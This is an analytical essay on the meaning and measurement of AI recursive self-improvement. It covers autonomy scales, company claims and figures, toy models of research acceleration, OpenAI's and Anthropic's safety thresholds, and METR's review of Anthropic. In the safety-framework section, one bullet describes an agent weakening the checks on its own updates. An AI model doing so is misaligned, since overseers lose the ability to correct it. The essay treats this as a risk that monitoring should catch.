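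Both axes of the grid take the objective as given, so neither records whether it is still the right one. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research methods appears in three separate places, and the grid doesn't show that these are stages in one system's development. The survey can include only what companies publish about their internal work.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a similar term, *operational closure*, for something different: the fraction χ of a potential gain that survives the whole development process. If a is the potential gain in later research productivity from better AI, the realized gain is

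g = χa

Suppose two labs have AI systems with the same potential gain, a = 10. In the first, people review the system's proposals quickly and use most of the good ones, so χ = 0.8 and g = 8. In the second, nobody intervenes, but most proposals fail their tests or never reach the next model, so χ = 0.2 and g = 2. The first lab's process is less autonomous, but the lab gets four times as much gain from its AI.

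### What the level schemes grade

Of the several schemes that place AI systems on a scale, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has the clearest scale of autonomy. It has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0, AI performs only the calculations and searches that people request. The levels measure only how much people intervene, so a Level 3 system could make an important discovery and a Level 5 system could get its results wrong.

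Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham also quotes, define autonomy by what would happen if the people or the AI systems were removed. Imagine a lab that makes 100 units of progress a month with both. It reaches *adequacy* when it could make some progress without the people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people, for example if it would make 30 units without the AI and 40 without the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output above 100. A lab could reach supremacy even if its AI systems always followed the same research procedure.

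*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets levels from L0 to L5 according to what a robot system changes, what counts as a task, and how far the gain extends beyond that task. A capability-level update changes the parts that carry out tasks. A meta-level update has to change the improvement mechanism, such as its objective, curriculum or selection criterion, and keep the change for later improvement. Running the existing mechanism again does not qualify, even if it updates some component that only the mechanism uses.

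The coding agent that rewrites its learning rules under an engineer's supervision would therefore score low on a scale of human intervention, but its rewrite is still a meta-level update by the robot paper's criterion.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint from September 2026, combines autonomy and recursion in one scale with five levels. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), people lead most of the development at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels become better at identifying their weaknesses and deciding how to address them, and eventually at improving how they improve. A single scale works best if autonomy and recursion increase together. It is less useful for the supervised coding agent, which already revises how it improves but cannot install a revision by itself. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that because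 the paper describes a gradual handover, there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, defines the term broadly. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement, and offers a taxonomy of related activity. The cleaning program could count under that definition, at least if a line of models can be a self. The paper also reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

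The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, is trying to distinguish routine AI development from true recursion. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks where the line falls and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Grading configurations makes sense because the same model could be a routine coding assistant in one harness and rewrite its own learning rules in another. Under its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the institute plans monitoring for systems that can modify their own behaviour. That description fits the coding agent better than M1, even if an engineer approves the agent's changes, because M1 only wrote a program for someone else's training run.

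### How companies and researchers use the term

Companies' definitions of recursive self-improvement range from any AI feedback on model development to fully autonomous work, according to the Associated Press report *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes the same range, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves without them.

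Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has described both ends of the range of what recursive self-improvement can mean. In passages that Cunningham quotes from Clark's newsletter, the "maximalist" version is an AI system that can autonomously design its own successor, while in the "prosaic" version AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. The first specifies who does the design and the second how fast the work goes, so they differ in more than degree.

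Anthropic uses the maximalist definition. Its 2026 report *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says the company has not reached that point. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely. It defines its nearer milestones by the work a system can do. In September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

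Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated. His claim is literally true only if each model does enough of the work to count as the maker of the next.

The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are self-reported, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
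| Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Who wrote the code | Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) |
| Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as before | The volume of code | Business Standard |
| Anthropic staff typically estimate four times the output with AI | The impressions of 130 employees | Business Standard |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development | Work that Claude can mostly complete from a high-level prompt, under supervision | Los Angeles Times |
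| OpenAI's median researcher uses about $600 of AI a day, up from about $50 in April | Spending | Willison (2026) |

None of these figures measures how much the AI's work improved the next model. A script that formats charts and a better training algorithm both add to the volume of merged code. Anthropic cautions that its productivity figures probably overstate the true gain. Business Standard gives 2024 as the starting point for the eightfold increase, while *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2023. The 26% share comes closer to measuring autonomy, but under the definition of "leads", people may still choose the task, write the prompt and supervise the result.

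METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the only outside check, an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the benefit comes from their using AI as a research assistant. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, summarized the study as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which makes the study harder for others to check.

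So Anthropic has not achieved recursive self-improvement by its own definition, but the whole industry did so years ago by Thickstun's looser one. The researcher Yang sides with the stricter usage in Der Spiegel (2026), because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and have to check its work line by line. These are good reasons to deny that AI development is autonomous, but they don't settle whether it is recursive, since a model can still change how the next one is made when a person chooses the file and reads every line. The newsletter Turing Post instead asks whether the gains make the next round of research more effective, which is a question about recursion no matter how much people do.

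### Is there a self at all?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to anything definite. He argues that self-improvement depends on particular automated signals that replace human judgment on particular tasks. Training works well where a machine can check the answers, as it often can with code. A system also needs new and varied input, but many copies of one model tend to supply similar input. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

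As evidence, he cites an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents used feedback poorly and did not abandon approaches that were clearly failing.

This is a strong objection to the claim that a model could improve indefinitely by itself. It is weaker against a claim about a company, where people can supply new directions and reject bad results. But then the self includes those people, and a company that credits the whole gain to its model has changed what counts as the self partway through the argument. The experiment tested how well agents do research alone, so it does not rule out recursion under human direction either.

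Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He was responding partly to A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it used earlier results to change how it approached later experiments, and the model's benchmark performance rose modestly.

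A-Evolve-Training works on training, so it addresses part of Bentley's demand, though only for another model. Recursion doesn't require every part of a system to improve, even if the system is defined to include hardware, as it is in Gong and colleagues' notation. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, can rewrite its whole program without building a new computer. If a system had to produce everything it depends on, even an AI company wouldn't qualify, since it usually buys its chips. Bentley's point is better taken as a limit on how far a loop can go, because a system that can't improve its hardware may run out of useful changes to its software. He also notes that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have refined systems through feedback for decades, which is a good reason not to call every feedback loop recursive.

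### Has the term become marketing?

*When intelligence learns to invent itself*, a trade-press article, complains that people now call almost anything involving repetition recursive. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. He points out that Anthropic published its figures and commissioned METR's study in the months before its planned public offering, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors see a rising share of AI-written code as a step towards something much larger.

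The looseness can also make ordinary work sound alarming. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, worries that fear of recursion will make any use of AI to improve AI look dangerous. He defines weak recursion as a technology being a key input into making better versions of itself, and distinguishes this from letting AI control the development of its successors, which he opposes. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in tools that others find mundane.

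A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, and under its own strict definition, Anthropic has to say that it has not yet achieved recursive self-improvement. But it is a problem when a company defines the term as AI autonomously building its successor and then reports figures about code. Readers could judge the claim better if the company stated its system boundary, what the AI changed, which decisions people made, and how an earlier model performed on the same job. Sarma and colleagues find that leading AI companies do not systematically report the share of their research that is automated, the computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Only the last of these measures what the AI contributed to its successors.

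## Why faster progress is a separate criterion

A company could disclose exactly what each of its models contributed to the next one and still leave open whether new models were arriving any faster. When people say that AI is improving itself, they may be making any of four claims about the loop in which each model helps to build its successor:

- **It is recursive.** The changed system takes part in producing the next change.
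- **It speeds progress up.** Improvements arrive sooner than they would without the loop.
- **It sustains its own acceleration.** Each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner still, without extra staff, chips or money from outside.
- **It produces an intelligence explosion.** The acceleration continues until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion." In the passage that Salvaggio quotes, Good moves directly from machines that can design better machines to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow. That step assumes that the machines' design ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of designing the next machine.

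### A recursive loop that slows down

Suppose a lab takes 12 months to make an improvement. The improved AI then multiplies the lab's research productivity, meaning the amount of research it completes in a month, by a factor g. But the easy ideas are gone, so another improvement of the same size needs c times as much research. The time for the nth improvement, in months, is

T(n) = 12 × (c/g)^(n−1)

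| Case | g | c | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives no help | 1 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| Recursive but slowing | 1.5 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| Recursive and steady | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Recursive and accelerating | 2 | 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

In the slowing case, each generation of AI makes the lab 50% more productive, but each improvement still takes a third longer than the last. Without the AI, the fourth improvement would take 96 months instead of 28. So the claim "AI is speeding up our research" can be true compared with a lab that has no AI, even if improvements are coming more slowly than they did last year.

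In the accelerating case, the total time never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months, however many improvements we count. Taken literally, this means the lab would make infinitely many improvements in four years, which is the most extreme form of the explosion. A small change to the assumptions prevents this. Suppose that half of the first 12 months goes to a training run that no amount of research can shorten, and only the other half shrinks as in the last row. The times are then 12, 10.5, 9.4 and 8.5 months, and they never fall below 6, so progress accelerates with every generation but never reaches twice its original pace.

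Acceleration also doesn't show that a loop is sustaining itself. If the lab in the slowing case adds enough staff and computers to multiply its productivity by a further 1.6 each time, successive improvements take 12, 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months. The loop alone would still be slowing down, and the slowdown would return once the lab stopped expanding, but someone who saw only the release dates might attribute the acceleration to the AI.

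### Less time, more work

Sunehag argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as each comparable improvement takes more total work than the last. When labs use agents to write code and run experiments, much of the work moves from people to machines. If human effort limited the pace, the lab speeds up, even if the machines do far more work than the people did.

With invented numbers, a lab of ten researchers might look like this:

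| Improvement | Researcher-months | Machine-hours | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 120 | 1 million | 12 |
| 2nd | 60 | 4 million | 6 |
| 3rd | 30 | 16 million | 3 |

If we count a researcher-month as equal to 10,000 machine-hours, the total work rises from 2.2 million units to 4.6 million and then 16.3 million. The third improvement takes a quarter of the time of the first but more than seven times the work. On this count there is no recursive gain, since each successor needs more work than its producer did. By the third improvement, the lab is also using machines at 64 times its original rate. Once it can't get more of them, computing will limit the pace, and the growing amount of work will start to make improvements take longer.

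AI can also add to the material people use to build the next model. Sunehag cites GitHub, a code-sharing site, which reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code becomes training data. He compares this with writing and printing, which sped up progress by preserving and sharing knowledge. He thinks such changes can produce an S-shaped curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up, and then brings smaller gains. People in the middle of such a curve would find it hard to tell whether an explosion was beginning.

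Some accelerations in AI progress owe little or nothing to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that the people responsible made the advance without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic described its interviews as the most direct evidence for this, and also as the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

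### Why safety frameworks watch the rate

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for stronger precautions. A framework that used a structural definition, such as "the system revises its own update procedure", would have applied in 2023 to STOP, a short program that got better at noisy parity problems. It might not apply to a lab where people direct all the research and AI assistants double their speed, though that lab matters much more to anyone preparing for dangerous capabilities.

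The rate of progress matters because preparation takes time. If a government needs a year to write a rule, or a company needs three months to test a safeguard, doubling the pace means models will have advanced twice as far by the time the work is finished. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives a similar reason in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the extreme case that developers watch for, in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

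The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches **High** if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches **Critical** if it can fully automate AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to show this. The leading indicator is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

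Anthropic's test is a sustained twofold acceleration of progress that is attributable to AI. Its earlier policy put more weight on replacing people. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* (2025) reported that extra protections would apply to a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or that sped up development too much. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still relied mainly on whether AI could replace entry-level researchers, and used a survey of 16 staff to answer that question. METR (2026) objected that the survey was weak evidence and that the argument overlooked how progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. This objection supports testing the rate of progress, because a lab can speed up a great deal without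 replacing anyone.

The tests would treat the same lab differently:

- **People direct the work, and AI doubles the pace.** Anthropic's test catches this. OpenAI's High level probably does too, but the lagging indicator for Critical requires a fivefold speed-up.
- **An agent surpasses human researchers, but progress hasn't sped up yet.** OpenAI's leading indicator catches this. Anthropic's test has to wait for the effect on the pace.
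- **People make a breakthrough that doubles the pace.** The condition about AI excludes this from Anthropic's test, provided someone can identify the cause. OpenAI's lagging indicator concerns what a model causes, so it has the same difficulty.
- **AI's help exactly offsets harder problems.** In the steady case above, the lab becomes eight times as productive by the fourth improvement, and its pace doesn't change. A comparison with the past finds nothing. A comparison with the same lab without AI would find a large effect.
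- **An agent weakens the checks on its own updates.** Neither company's test is designed for this, because it needs no unusual capability and may not speed anything up. Gong and colleagues' structural distinction would identify the danger.

Requiring an acceleration to be sustained screens out brief jumps but delays the warning. If a company waits six months to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, its models will have improved by as much as they would have in a year at the old pace.

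The test is also separate from Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires a system to design its own successor autonomously. In June 2026, Anthropic said the remaining gap was judgement, since Claude could carry out a well-specified experiment as well as skilled people but was much worse at choosing goals. The company could therefore cross its safety threshold long before achieving what it calls recursive self-improvement.

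### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the rate is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026 and based on work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Salvaggio calls the report commissioned. Anthropic did invite METR, but Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development* (2026) notes that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

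Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. METR's staff had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. They measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

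METR's overall judgement allows for a slightly wider range than that interval. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Finding the cause of the acceleration was harder. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

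Staff reports suggest a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering the informal polls, and a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

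Estimates from code have the same problem. Kwa (2026), writing for METR in July, started from Anthropic's reported eightfold increase in merged code. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and found in every economic model he tried that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, a researcher's output can grow faster than overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that speeding up engineering 1.6 times makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. For example, if engineering takes 40% of a project's time and becomes 1.6 times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/1.6 = 85% as long, which makes it about 1.18 times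 faster.

METR's index avoids these conversions by measuring the models themselves, but it may overstate general progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where training works best. The growth rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. But METR may have underestimated how much automation will still add to progress.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and that its conclusions depended on it. McCandlish says this is because details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a real reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the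 most important steps.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose through the autumn. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document published with the model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times.

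Much of the gap between these figures and METR's comes from differences in dates and data. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes. METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. But dates don't explain the whole gap. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration already under way.

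Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's test counts only acceleration attributable to AI, so whether she is right also depends on how much of the increase AI caused. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, other causes alone would have brought the pace to 1.18, and AI multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, which is short of two. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.8/1.36, or just over two.

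The calculation assumes that the old pace would have continued without AI. If problems have been getting harder, the pace might instead have dropped, say to 0.9 times the old one, and AI would then have multiplied it by 2.1. That would require AI to account for more than the whole rise, which goes further than METR's central estimate. Still, the same benchmark scores can put Anthropic above or below its own threshold, depending on the baseline. The published evidence allows for a twofold effect of AI but doesn't establish it. When METR's report came out, McCandlish promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy.

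### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace is evidence that AI speeds up progress, but much weaker evidence that the loop sustains its own acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute that keeps growing at its old rate can still account for much of the progress. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating with outside inputs such as compute held constant, and no lab has reported testing this.

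In July 2026, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for METR. They model how AI may speed up AI research and examine whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. In the simple model above, that depends on whether g stays larger than c. A benchmark curve doesn't show either number. A lab with g = 2 and c = 1.5 has the same release dates as a lab with g = 4 and c = 3, but if AI's contribution stopped growing, each new improvement would take 1.5 times as long as the last in the first lab and three times as long in the second.

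METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as limits on data, computing or new algorithms, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as more information arrived, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Others have extended the curves anyway. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. This projection is about who does the research, so even if it proves correct, the automated lab could fall in any of the three recursive rows of the table.
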